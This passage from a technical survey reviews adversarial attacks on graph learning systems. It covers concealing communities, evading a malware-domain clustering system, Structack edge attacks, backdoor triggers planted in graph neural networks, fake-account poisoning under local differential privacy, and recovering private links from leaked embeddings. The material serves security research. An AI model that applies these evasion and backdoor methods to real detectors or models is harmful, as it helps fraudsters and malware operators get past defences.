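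Lowering the score does not necessarily hide the community, though. After both changes, the two triangles are still the division with the highest modularity, so an algorithm that finds that division will still return them. The earlier four-flip swap, which deleted 1-2 and 5-6 and added 1-5 and 2-6, does hide them, because it lowers their score to 0.071, below the 0.122 of a division that puts nodes 1 and 5 in one group and the other four nodes in another.

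Waniek and colleagues measure success by what the detection algorithm returns. Suppose it finds $N$ communities and the hidden group's members are spread over $r$ of them, with at most $s$ members in any one. Let $q$ be the share of outsiders who end up in a community with at least one member. With equal weight on the two parts, the measure of concealment is

$$\mu=\frac12\left(\frac{r-1}{(N-1)\,s}+q\right).$$

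It is 0 if the algorithm finds exactly the hidden group. If the algorithm returns the division with nodes 1 and 5 on their own, the triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 has $\mu=0.75$. (The formula for $q$ in the 2016 paper leaves out a condition and, as printed, always equals 1. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, give it with the condition.)

Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms on networks that included three terrorist networks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and randomly generated graphs. DICE hid the chosen community with varying success and was least effective against Infomap. The balance between removing and adding links made little difference. This matters in practice because members can remove links among themselves whenever they like, but need an outsider's consent to add a new one. The best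 set of changes would depend on the analyst's algorithm, which the group is unlikely to know, so Waniek and colleagues did not tailor DICE to any particular algorithm.

They also proposed a way for one person to look less important. The person cuts the link to a well-connected friend, then introduces that friend to several less connected ones. This lowers the person's degree and can lower other measures of centrality, while the new indirect routes preserve some of the person's influence. Finding the best set of changes is NP-complete for closeness and betweenness centrality, but the simple method worked well in simulations.

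Other attackers want to raise a centrality score. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs* (2024), users add random noise to their lists of connections before sending them to a data collector, and the attacker controls fake users who send false lists. In the version designed for the largest gain, the fake users claim links to chosen targets and add no noise. The attack uses no embedding model, but it still exploits the way the collector gathers the lists.

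### DICE against graph networks

Later tests on graph networks often use a different version of DICE, which removes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. This version requires the class labels, so its results do not show what an attacker can do with structure alone. It is a fairly weak attack for its budget. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024), raising DICE's budget from 2 to 10 per cent of one network's edges only lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.40 to 80.62 per cent.

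Manatova and colleagues tested the original version of DICE against DMoN, which uses a modified GCN to assign nodes to communities. DMoN maximises a relaxed form of modularity during training, so DICE disturbs the quantity that DMoN optimises. The tests used synthetic networks of 1,000 nodes, each with 32 numerical features.

The attack worked best when communities already had many outside links and their features overlapped. In the most favourable case, about 80 per cent of outsiders ended up in a detected community with some of the hidden group's members. The attack worked least well when a community had few outside links and distinctive features. In DMoN, each node's own features feed into the output separately, which probably helps the model recognise members whose links have changed. Deleting links inside the community worked better than adding links to outsiders.

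Manatova and colleagues then built a version of DICE that also edits features, and it matched or beat the original in every setting. DICE thus assumes that the learner groups densely linked nodes together and has little information besides the links.

### Hiding malware from a clustering system

Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, attacked Pleiades, a system that companies already used to look for malware that contacts its operator through computer-generated domain names. (This Chen is not the first author of the survey.) Most of the generated names do not exist, so infected computers produce many failed lookups. Pleiades builds a graph linking each computer to the non-existent domains it has looked up, then embeds the domains and clusters them. A classifier uses the spelling of the names in each cluster to predict which malware family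 produced them.

The defender's graph came from a large US telecommunications company and contained, on an average day, 262,000 computers and 1.8 million domains. Chen and colleagues considered three levels of knowledge:

| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Its own infected computers and public information |
| Moderate | A smaller graph as well, here one from a US university with 8,782 computers |
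| Perfect | The defender's whole graph |

These levels describe only how much of the graph the attacker knows. At every level, the attacker knows the algorithms and their settings and has access to the classifier or a good copy of it. Sun and colleagues' data-objective attacker, by contrast, has the data but not the model.

In one attack, the malware looks up an innocent-looking decoy domain for every domain it really uses. The decoy is linked to exactly the same computers as the real domain, so no method that uses only edges can tell the two apart. They should end up in the same cluster, where the decoys confuse the classifier. When Pleiades clustered domains with a singular value decomposition, the attack raised the share of malware clusters that the classifier mislabelled from 0.4 to 100 per cent. With node2vec instead, the share of correct labels fell from 89 to 0.8 per cent, and with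 a community-detection algorithm, from 80 to 2 per cent.

Knowing more of the graph did not clearly help the attacker. Even with minimal knowledge, the probability the classifier gave the correct family fell to zero for 84 per cent of the new clusters. The extra lookups also raised little suspicion, because about nine tenths of the infected computers were already among the 5 per cent with the most failed lookups.

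The other attack splits the malware's activity into pieces too small for the embedding to preserve. Chen and colleagues started with a group of 10 infected computers and 618 domains, then reduced either the number of domains or the number of computers that looked up each one. The decomposition kept only 35 dimensions, so small groups ended up in one huge mixed cluster. This attacker tries to hide in the part of the graph that a low-rank embedding discards, while Bojchevski and Günnemann's attacker tries to enlarge that part.

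An attacker with minimal knowledge, who had to choose the reduction at random, would have succeeded about 75 per cent of the time against the decomposition and 71 per cent against node2vec. An attacker with the whole graph could test a reduction first to make sure it worked. Success also depended on the embedding's settings. The group originally used 48 per cent of the possible links between its computers and domains. The attacker could keep all of these links and still hide when the embedding had 35 dimensions, but had to cut them to about 10 per cent of the possible links when it had 200.

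Chen and colleagues call their attack evasion, since the classifier stays fixed. But Pleiades computes a new embedding from each day's traffic, so the attack's effect on the embedding is closer to poisoning. The attack is also unusually realistic, because the attacker changes only the behaviour of computers it already controls.

### Structack: linking nodes with few connections

In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) tested how much an attacker who knows only the adjacency matrix can damage a GCN. The attacker has no access to features, labels, parameters or predictions, but can add up to $k$ edges between any nodes before training.

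Their choice of nodes comes from the way a GCN weights messages. Leaving out the nonlinear function and the learned weights, each layer computes

$$h_u^{(l)}=\sum_{v\in N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_ud_v}}\,h_v^{(l-1)},$$

where $N(u)$ contains $u$ and its neighbours, and each degree $d$ includes the node's link to itself. After $K$ layers, the features of node $w$ have reached node $u$ along every walk of $K$ steps between them. The weight of a walk is the product of the weights of its steps. Each node in the middle of the walk takes part in two steps, so it contributes $1/\sqrt d$ twice, or $1/d$. Nodes $u$ and $w$, at the ends, contribute $1/\sqrt d$ once each. The influence of $w$ on $u$ is therefore

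$$\frac{\partial h_u^{(K)}}{\partial h_w^{(0)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_ud_w}}\sum_{\text{walks}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{d_{v_i}}.$$

Hussain and colleagues conclude that a neighbour's influence falls as $(d_ud_w)^{-1/2}$, so adding an edge between two nodes with few links should do the most harm. This relation is exact for a single layer but only a tendency in deeper networks, where the number of walks and the degrees along them also vary.

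The result depends on the GCN's degree normalisation. If a network averages the vectors of a node's neighbours, each step is weighted by $1/d$, where $d$ is the receiving node's degree, and the degree of $w$ drops out of the leading factor. If it adds the vectors, neither degree appears. Low-degree nodes may still be good targets for other reasons, for example because they have few genuine neighbours to outweigh a false one, but the derivation does not cover these. Hussain and colleagues leave other forms of normalisation to future work.

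To decide which nodes to connect, they rely on the observation that GCNs work well when nodes in the same community share a label. Distant nodes usually belong to different communities, so an edge between them should mislead the network. The full attack has three steps:

1. Rank the nodes by a measure of centrality, such as degree or PageRank, and take the $2k$ lowest.
2. Split them into the $k$ lowest and the rest, then pair each node in one half with a node in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as small as possible.
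3. Add an edge between the nodes in each pair.

The measure of similarity can be the distance between two nodes, the density of links between their communities, or Katz similarity, which counts the walks between the two nodes and gives shorter walks more weight. With $k=2$ on the six-node graph, ranking by degree selects nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6. No matter how the attacker splits these nodes, pairing by distance produces two new edges between the triangles.

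Hussain and colleagues added 5 per cent more edges to the graph, then trained a GCN on it. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in per cent. PGD follows gradients computed with the victim's own parameters, while Metattack uses features, some labels and a surrogate model. DICE is the version that uses labels.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PolBlogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.90 | 83.44 | 85.11 | 94.66 | 86.51 |
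| Random edges | 72.64 | 80.56 | 82.24 | 83.57 | 85.90 |
| Structack, PageRank and Katz | 71.67 | 78.40 | 80.06 | 75.99 | 84.08 |
| Structack, PageRank and communities | 71.67 | 78.85 | 80.51 | 75.25 | 84.54 |
| DICE | 70.63 | 80.09 | 80.74 | 82.44 | 83.32 |
| Metattack | 69.21 | 76.83 | 80.01 | 76.98 | – |
| PGD | 63.80 | 75.15 | 80.17 | 83.28 | 82.58 |

Structack did about as well as the better-informed attacks on Cora-ML and slightly better on PolBlogs. On Cora, it lowered accuracy by 5.04 points, but random edges alone lowered it by 2.88. On Citeseer, it lowered accuracy by almost nothing, while PGD lowered it by 8 points. Structack's main advantage is speed. On Pubmed, a version that used degree and communities took less than two minutes, while PGD took about 26 hours.

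Choosing the nodes and pairing them mattered to different degrees on different graphs. On Cora, choosing nodes by PageRank and linking them at random lowered accuracy to 78.99 per cent, close to the full attack. On PolBlogs, the same approach lowered accuracy only to 82.73 per cent, hardly more than fully random edges did, so most of the full attack's effect there must have come from the pairing. A 5 per cent budget on PolBlogs is 835 edges, with 1,670 ends to place among only 1,222 blogs, so there was little room to select blogs with few links. The blogs also have only two labels, so an edge between communities can easily connect blogs with different labels.

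The only model attacked in these tests was a GCN with the same normalisation as in the derivation. Structack does not require the attacker to know the model, but these results don't show whether it works on DeepWalk or on a graph neural network that averages over each node's neighbours.

### How soon the changes become noticeable

Hussain and colleagues also measured how many edges an attacker can add before the graph looks different. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the distribution of degrees before and after the attack. They did the same for the local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked. An attack counted as unnoticeable if neither test showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level.

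| Largest unnoticeable change, as a percentage of edges | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PolBlogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Structack, by degree or PageRank | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DICE | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Metattack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | – |
| PGD | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |

The accuracy figures above are for changes of 5 per cent, so Structack would have failed the test on every network. Metattack would also have failed on every network where it ran, but PGD would have passed on four of the five.

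Structack's limits are low because it adds edges between the least connected nodes. Each new edge raises the degree of two such nodes by one, so nearly all the changes fall at the bottom of the degree distribution. For two graphs with $n$ nodes, the test finds a significant difference when the gap between their distributions exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. On Cora, that is 3.9 per cent of the 2,485 nodes, or about 96. A change of 0.75 per cent of the edges affects 76 nodes and passes, but a change of 1 per cent affects 100 and fails. The same calculation gives the limits in the table for the other four networks. An attacker who spread the edges over nodes with a wider range of degrees could probably add more before failing the test, but the attack would lose some of its strength.

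The test assumes that the owner has a clean copy of the graph and that nothing else has changed. Hussain and colleagues point out that real networks constantly gain and lose edges, which makes such a comparison less practical. Other tests look for the false edges themselves. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports results for a detector based on GCNSVD, a GCN that works on a low-rank version of the graph. On Cora, the detector scored 0.819 for Structack's edges and 0.675 for random ones, with higher scores meaning better detection. Structack's deliberately chosen edges were thus easier to find than random ones, as well as more harmful.

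### Why other attackers choose well-connected nodes

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) give almost the opposite advice in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. Their attacker looks for the few reachable nodes with the most influence over the whole graph and changes their features after training. This is an evasion attack, and it adds no edges.

They consider a network that averages the vectors of neighbours. Under some simplifying assumptions, changing the features of node $i$ raises the expected loss in proportion to

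$$I_i=\sum_{j}\left[P^{L}\right]_{ji},$$

where $P$ contains the step probabilities of a random walk that can also stay where it is, and $L$ is the number of layers. In other words, a node is important if walks that start all over the graph tend to end there. With one layer on the six-node graph, the score is 1.17 for node 3 and 0.92 for node 1.

The two recommendations differ because a new edge adds a single connection, whereas a changed feature spreads through all the connections a node already has. In an ordinary GCN, a node with more neighbours has less weight on each link but more weight in total. Node 1 receives a weight of 0.33 from node 2 but only 0.29 from node 3, which has more neighbours. Across all the nodes it reaches, including itself, node 3 has a total weight of 1.08, compared with 0.96 for node 1.

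*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* shows that, for a GCN without nonlinear functions, an attacker who can spread a fixed amount of change over all the nodes' features does the most damage by changing each node in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the node's degree. This holds for any number of layers because the vector of $\sqrt{d}$ values is the leading eigenvector of the normalised adjacency matrix, so every layer passes it on without shrinking it.

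Ma and colleagues limited the attacker to 1 per cent of the nodes and excluded the most connected tenth, on the grounds that bot accounts are easier to control than celebrities'. They also found that the highest-scoring nodes often influence the same part of the graph, so changing another one raises the loss without adding many new errors. Their corrected method chooses one node at a time, skips its neighbours, and stops counting nodes where its earlier choices have probably already caused errors.

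| Nodes changed on Cora | Accuracy of a two-layer GCN (%) | Accuracy of a seven-layer JK-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Random nodes | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Highest degree allowed | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| Highest importance score | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Corrected score | 78.5 | 52.7 |

JK-Net, which combines the outputs of all its layers, was far more vulnerable than the GCN. Choosing nodes by the uncorrected importance score damaged JK-Net less than choosing them at random. Against the GCN, choosing the most connected of the allowed nodes worked as well as the corrected method. Ma and colleagues assumed four layers in every test, so the attacker did not need to know the network's real depth.

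Choosing the nodes required only the graph, but choosing how to change their features required the model's gradients. Ma and colleagues averaged these gradients over all the nodes to decide which 2 per cent of features to alter, and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker could get such rough information from knowledge of the subject, for instance that age matters when predicting income. That is plausible for some data, but the experiments did not test it. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), used a single set of feature changes for each dataset against three kinds of network, but still derived it from gradients.

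In *A Separation Principle*, the best attack combines the $\sqrt d$ pattern with a direction in feature space that depends only on the learned weights, so an attacker who knows only the graph can work out which nodes to change but not how to change their features. Replacing either the pattern or the direction with a random one reduced the damage by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features, and made the attack no better than a random one on graphs with binary features.

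### Structural attacks since 2025

Few recent attacks rely on structure alone. GOttack, from 2025, groups nodes by their positions in small subgraphs, but *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* counts it among methods that use structure only as an additional signal for scoring changes. Ngo and colleagues ran three sets of tests that ranked attacks, with 1 as the strongest. GOttack's average ranks were 4.07, 2.60 and 3.07. Nettack, which uses features and labels as well as structure, averaged 1.53 in one set.

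PEANUT, from 2026, needs no gradients, but Kohli and Sikdar still give the attacker the victim's output for every node.

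## Hidden triggers and fake nodes in the training graph

A backdoor leaves the victim model working normally except on inputs that contain a planted pattern, called the trigger. This suits a fraudster who wants to get past a bank's fraud detector for months, because the bank would investigate or replace the detector if it saw it getting worse. Sun and colleagues class backdoors as data-objective attacks because the attacker only adds misleading signals to the dataset, but this is true of only one of the two attacks they cite.

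### Planting a subgraph

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, attacked models that label whole graphs. In their Twitter data, each graph contains one user, the accounts that follow or are followed by that user, and the links among them. The label records whether the user is fake. If the model's owner collects training graphs from the public, malicious users can submit poisoned ones.

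The attacker generates a trigger, a random subgraph of $t$ nodes in which each pair is joined with probability $\rho$. In a small share of the training graphs, the attacker picks $t$ nodes at random, replaces the links among them with those of the trigger, and changes the graph's label to a target label such as "genuine". The owner then trains the model as usual, and it learns to associate the trigger with the target label. Later, the attacker plants the same trigger in the graph of a fake user.

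Suppose the trigger is a triangle and the attacker picks nodes 1, 4 and 6 of the six-node graph. The edge 4-6 already exists, so the attacker adds only 1-4 and 1-6. A triangle would be a poor trigger because the graph already contains two, and a planted one would be indistinguishable from them. A large group of nodes all linked to one another would be rarer, but a defender could search for it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues therefore use random subgraphs.

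The default settings were $\rho=0.8$, a trigger a fifth of the size of an average graph, and 5 per cent of the training graphs poisoned. On Twitter, the trigger had 13 nodes and went into about 49 of the 987 training graphs.

Backdoor researchers use two main measures. The attack success rate is the share of test graphs that get the target label once they contain the trigger, counting only graphs whose true label is different. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on graphs without the trigger, which the attack should barely change. (Zhang, Jia and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the unpoisoned network and call the poisoned network's figure "backdoor accuracy".) The table gives both measures in per cent, along with the share of graphs wrongly given the target label when the attacker carried out only part of the attack. The Bitcoin graphs represent transactions, labelled licit or illicit,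 and the COLLAB graphs represent researchers, labelled by field of physics.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean graphs, unpoisoned network | 73 | 71 | 78 |
| Accuracy on clean graphs, poisoned network | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Target label, no trigger anywhere | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| Target label, trigger in training graphs only | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| Target label, trigger in test graphs only | 51 | 24 | 52 |
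| Target label, trigger in both (attack success rate) | 78 | 82 | 75 |

The success rate overstates the backdoor's effect. On Bitcoin, the unpoisoned network already classified 40 per cent of illicit transactions as licit. On COLLAB, planting the trigger in the test graphs alone produced the target label 52 per cent of the time, so poisoning the training data added only 23 points. On Twitter, poisoning accounted for most of the success rate, raising it from 24 to 82 per cent.

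The network probably learned to notice an unusually dense patch of links rather than a particular shape. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues generated a new random trigger for every Twitter graph, the success rate was still 81 per cent. In another test, they used a sparser trigger and thinned out the Twitter graphs to various densities, and the success rate dipped when graph and trigger were equally dense. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing how dense the owner's graphs usually are.

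This attack needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the network. On Twitter, it succeeded 81 to 84 per cent of the time against three architectures. It assumes that the learner can detect dense patches, which was probably easy in these tests because the only node features were degrees, which a dense patch also changes. The attacker must also be able to change training labels.

### Writing the backdoor into the model

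The other attack that Sun and colleagues cite, GTA, begins with a trained network. Developers often download a pre-trained graph network, add a simple classifier and adjust the result for their task. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who alters the parameters of such a network and offers it for download.

The attacker doesn't know which classifier the developer will add, so GTA works on the embeddings. Let $f_{\theta_0}$ be the original network and $f_\theta$ the altered one, each of which turns a graph into a vector. The attack tries to make two averages small:

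$$\ell_{\text{atk}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert f_\theta(\tilde G)-f_\theta(G')\rVert,\qquad \ell_{\text{ret}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert f_\theta(G)-f_{\theta_0}(G)\rVert.$$

Here $\tilde G$ is a graph from another class with the trigger added, $G'$ is a graph from the target class, and $G$ is any clean graph. If the first average is small, graphs with the trigger end up among the target class, and almost any classifier will label them accordingly. If the second is small, clean graphs get nearly the same vectors as before. A small neural network designs a separate trigger for each graph, including its links and node features. (As printed, the procedure adjusts $\theta$ only to lower $\ell_{\text{ret}}$, which the original network already makes zero. The experiments presumably trained the network on graphs with triggers as well.)

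Xi and colleagues tested GTA on a public network that other researchers had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. With 1 per cent of the data from a toxicity task, the attack succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The success rate stayed between 90.1 and 99.5 per cent with three other kinds of classifier on top. GTA was less reliable when the task was to label nodes within one large graph, succeeding for 89.7 per cent of the nodes near a trigger in a Bitcoin network and 69.1 per cent in a network of Facebook pages.

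In another test, the attack targeted a detector that represents Android apps as graphs of function calls. The attacker could add only calls that do nothing, so that the malware would still run, and the attack succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time.

The attacker in GTA needs no knowledge of the final classifier but fully controls the network that produces the embeddings, so GTA is a poor example of a data-objective attack.

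### Backdoors without labels

Contrastive learning uses no labels, so the attacker can't simply relabel the poisoned examples. *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with an attack called GCBA. (This is not the team that attacked the contrastive loss in 2022.) The trigger is a single new node with chosen features, such as a dummy paper in a citation network. The attacker links it to the node they want the model to mislabel.

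In the poisoning version, the attacker links trigger nodes to a tenth of the nodes in the target class and publishes the dataset. When contrastive training randomly drops edges from its two copies of the graph, the link to the trigger sometimes survives in only one of them. Training then pulls the node's vector in the copy with the trigger towards its vector in the other copy, where it is an ordinary member of the target class. If the network learns this association, attaching the trigger to a node from another class should move that node's vector towards the target class.

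A test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggests that this mismatch between the copies isn't essential, although they consider it especially important. On Cora, the success rate was 81.2 per cent when the link was forced to survive in exactly one copy and 100 per cent when it was kept in both. Ordinary training, which mixes the cases, gave 96.2 per cent.

The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's contrastive method or its settings, but does need to recognise some members of the target class. The attacker trains a surrogate encoder to choose the trigger's features. On Cora, the success rate ranged from 73.3 to 100 per cent for three contrastive methods, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points across five datasets. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report a fairer measure, the "flipping rate", which leaves out nodes that a clean classifier would have put in the target class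 anyway. For one method on DBLP, another citation network, the success rate was 95.3 per cent and the flipping rate was 73.3 per cent.

The trigger is a single extra node, but its features may make it easier to spot than that suggests. By default, the attacker can change up to 30 per cent of them, which on Cora means up to 430 of 1,433 possible words, whereas a typical Cora paper contains fewer than twenty of those words.

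GCBA has two more versions, and both require the trained encoder. In one, the attacker edits the encoder's parameters, much as in GTA. This lowered clean accuracy on Cora by 8.8 to 9.8 points, which a developer might well notice. In the other, the attacker leaves the data and encoder alone and searches for a node that already has the desired effect. This is an evasion attack with one injected node, though Zhang, Chen and colleagues call it a "natural backdoor".

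### Which backdoors need only the data

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, a 2026 paper on images, divides backdoors in contrastive learning into two groups. In its scheme, some attackers only poison the data, while others need to know the encoder's architecture or control its training. Applied to graphs, this division separates attacks that Sun and colleagues put together:

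| Backdoor | What the attacker changes | Surrogate | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | Links and labels of some training graphs | None | None |
| GCBA, poisoning | Adds trigger nodes to the training graph | A contrastive encoder | None |
| GCBA, editing the encoder | The encoder's parameters | None needed | Full control of the encoder |
| GCBA, "natural" | Nothing before the model is in use | None needed | Can read the encoder |
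| GTA | The pre-trained network's parameters | None needed | Full control of the network, but not of the final classifier |

Only the first attack fits the data-objective class well. The poisoning version of GCBA changes only the data, but the attacker chooses the trigger by training a model that resembles the victim model.

Other attacks also use a surrogate model to decide where to put the trigger. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) describes one in which the attacker trains an ordinary graph network on clean data, uses an explanation tool to find the least important nodes in each graph, and replaces them with the trigger. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) instead describes an attack that changes only the training labels.

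High success rates are no longer unusual, and recent criticism concerns how realistic the triggers are. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the fixed subgraphs of Zhang, Jia and colleagues ignore node features, and that later attacks on node labels set no reasonable limits on trigger nodes' features. Attacks may also come to need less poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, reports that poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the training data can be enough, without labels or access to the model's parameters. That result comes from outside graph learning, however, and GCBA by default poisons a tenth of one class, a much larger share.

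### Fake users in a privacy-preserving system

Registering fake accounts is usually easier than changing other people's links or labels. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Devil's Hand*, study what such accounts can do in systems whose users don't trust the server. Each user adds random noise to their own features before sending them. The noise follows a rule called local differential privacy: for any true values $x$ and $x'$ and any report $y$,

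$$\Pr[y\mid x]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[y\mid x'].$$

A small $\epsilon$ means a report reveals little about the user. The server then repeatedly averages each user's reported features with their neighbours', which cancels out much of the noise, and trains a graph network on the result.

The attacker knows nothing about the targets' features, labels or neighbours, or about the server's model. Each target accepts one friend request from a fake account. The rules for adding noise are public, so the attacker knows which values the server will accept. The attacker also uses the average number of links per user to choose how many links to add between the fake accounts, so that this average stays the same.

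The fake nodes send extreme but permitted values, all in the same features, and averaging spreads these values to their neighbours. A typical paper in Cora has about four neighbours. If one fake node is linked to it, the average covers six nodes, including the paper itself, so the fake node contributes about a sixth. In the next round, the paper passes some of this on to its neighbours. Links among the fake nodes bring in more extreme values in the same features, whereas honest users' noise is spread across many features.

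He, Sun and colleagues argue that the attack makes the targets' vectors more variable without changing their average. But for typical numbers of neighbours, their inequality holds only if the fake values vary several times as much as genuine ones, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

The attack targeted 9 per cent of the nodes and created eight fake nodes for every ten targets, with $\epsilon=0.01$. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. GAT is a graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

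| Network | GCN, targets | GraphSAGE, targets | GAT, targets | GCN, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 84.2 → 66.1 | 82.7 → 62.3 | 83.1 → 67.8 | 77.3 → 62.1 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 76.4 → 62.9 | 71.9 → 55.2 | 77.9 → 54.9 | 64.5 → 60.4 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 81.4 → 74.3 | 78.5 → 55.0 | 77.7 → 72.2 | 79.1 → 74.3 |
| LastFM (social) | 89.2 → 79.1 | 81.8 → 54.8 | 84.3 → 58.9 | 82.5 → 77.2 |
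| Twitch (social) | 61.2 → 58.4 | 61.8 → 56.5 | 64.3 → 62.3 | 53.4 → 51.6 |
| Facebook (social) | 89.1 → 81.2 | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.6 → 73.4 | 88.4 → 83.2 |

On average, the targets' accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points with GCN, 17.1 with GraphSAGE and 13.6 with GAT. The small losses on Twitch are not very reassuring, because the dataset has only two classes and the models did little better than guessing before the attack.

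These are large attacks. On Facebook, the attacker would need about 1,600 fake accounts and 2,000 accepted friend requests. The fake accounts also have random labels, and if the server trains on those, some of the damage may come from the labels rather than the spread of extreme features. He, Sun and colleagues don't report a test with fake accounts that send ordinary noisy data, which would help separate the two effects.

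Stronger privacy made the attack more effective. In one set of tests, the average loss was 3 per cent at $\epsilon=1$ and 8.4 per cent at the stronger setting, $\epsilon=0.01$. More privacy requires more noise, so the server has to accept a wider range of values. Under the default noise rule, the range grows from about ±4 to ±400, before a scaling step that is the same in both cases.

This attacker has even less access than Sun and colleagues' data-objective attacker, who can read the data. The attack relies only on the assumption that the learner averages over neighbours, which is fairly safe because the design of these systems is public. The attack still lowered accuracy when He, Sun and colleagues switched off the server's initial averaging, but the GCN they trained afterwards still combines neighbours' vectors in both of its layers.

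## Recovering private links from released embeddings

Because most embedding methods place linked nodes close together, anyone who obtains the vectors can guess that nodes with similar vectors are linked. *Finding MNEMON* (2022) proposes such an attack and describes several ways the vectors might leak. For example, a company may send them to a dishonest analytics provider, or a researcher may accidentally publish a notebook that contains them.

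### Guessing links from closeness

The simplest method is to rank all pairs of nodes by the similarity of their vectors and treat the highest-ranked pairs as links. In the one-dimensional spectral embedding of the six-node graph, nodes 1 to 6 have the values 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. The seven closest pairs are exactly the seven edges. Of these, the bridge 3-4 is the farthest apart, at a distance of 1.12, while the closest unlinked pairs are 1.56 apart.

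This attacker needs the total number of links to know where to stop. Nearest-neighbour recovery instead links each node to the $k$ nodes with the closest vectors. With $k=2$, it finds six of the seven links but misses the bridge, because nodes 3 and 4 each have two closer neighbours in their own triangle. With $k=3$, it finds all seven but adds four false links (1-4, 2-4, 3-5 and 3-6), because nodes with only two real neighbours are still linked to a third node.

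Researchers usually score such guesses with two numbers. Precision $P$ is the share of claimed links that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real links that the attacker finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the example, $k=2$ gives a precision of 1, a recall of 6/7 and an F1 of 0.92. With $k=3$, precision is 7/11, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.78.

Some links don't affect the embedding. If the owner deletes the edge 1-2 and recomputes the embedding, all six values stay the same. Nodes 1 and 2 already had the same value, so the edge between them added nothing to the sum of squared differences that spectral embedding minimizes. The same is true of the edge 5-6. An attacker who knows that one of these two edges is missing therefore can't tell which from the embedding. Ranking pairs by closeness puts both pairs above all the others, which wrongly suggests that both are linked.

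### MNEMON: recovering a graph from the vectors alone

*Finding MNEMON* tested the two ways of guessing links on node2vec vectors for Cora, a real network. Nearest neighbours had an F1 of 0.438, but ranking all pairs by dot product scored only 0.004, which is close to chance. Dot products tend to be large for any two long vectors that point in roughly the same direction. The graph recovered by ranking had more than eight times as many triangles as the real one, so the method probably concentrated its guesses on a small group of nodes.

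The MNEMON attack tries to improve on nearest neighbours. The attacker has the matrix of vectors and knows roughly what kind of graph it came from, such as a citation network. The attacker does not know the embedding method, cannot query the model and has no part of the private graph.

The attacker begins by estimating how many links the average node has. Networks of the same kind tend to have similar averages, so *Finding MNEMON* repeatedly sampled two public citation networks, Pubmed and DBLP, and estimated about 5 for Cora, whose real average is about 4. For a Facebook graph, it sampled six other Facebook networks and a Twitter network and estimated 46, while the real average is about 44. The attacker then draws a first graph by linking each node to about that many others, mostly those with similar vectors, with some randomness.

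Next, the attacker replaces the ordinary distance between vectors with one that adapts to the data:

$$\phi(h_v,h_u)=1-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(w_i\circ h_v,\;w_i\circ h_u).$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and each of the $m=16$ learned vectors $w_i$ gives some entries more weight than others. A fixed distance can suit one part of a graph but not another. For example, if a long chain joins two dense clusters, linked nodes in the chain may be farther apart than unlinked nodes in a cluster.

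The last component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. A GCN computes a new vector $z_i$ for each node from the current graph and the released vectors. The autoencoder then gives each pair of nodes a link probability of $1/(1+e^{-z_i\cdot z_j})$. Training penalises failing to rebuild the current graph, linking nodes whose released vectors are far apart, and producing isolated nodes or too many links. A link that the network can't rebuild from the rest of the graph is likely to be a mistake. The attacker averages the link probabilities with the first graph, draws a new set of links from the averages, and returns to the adaptive distance step, for up to 400 rounds.

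The table shows MNEMON's F1 score with 256-dimensional vectors, and the brackets give its relative gain over nearest neighbours. NetSMF factorises an approximation of DeepWalk's matrix. Actor is a network that links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages.

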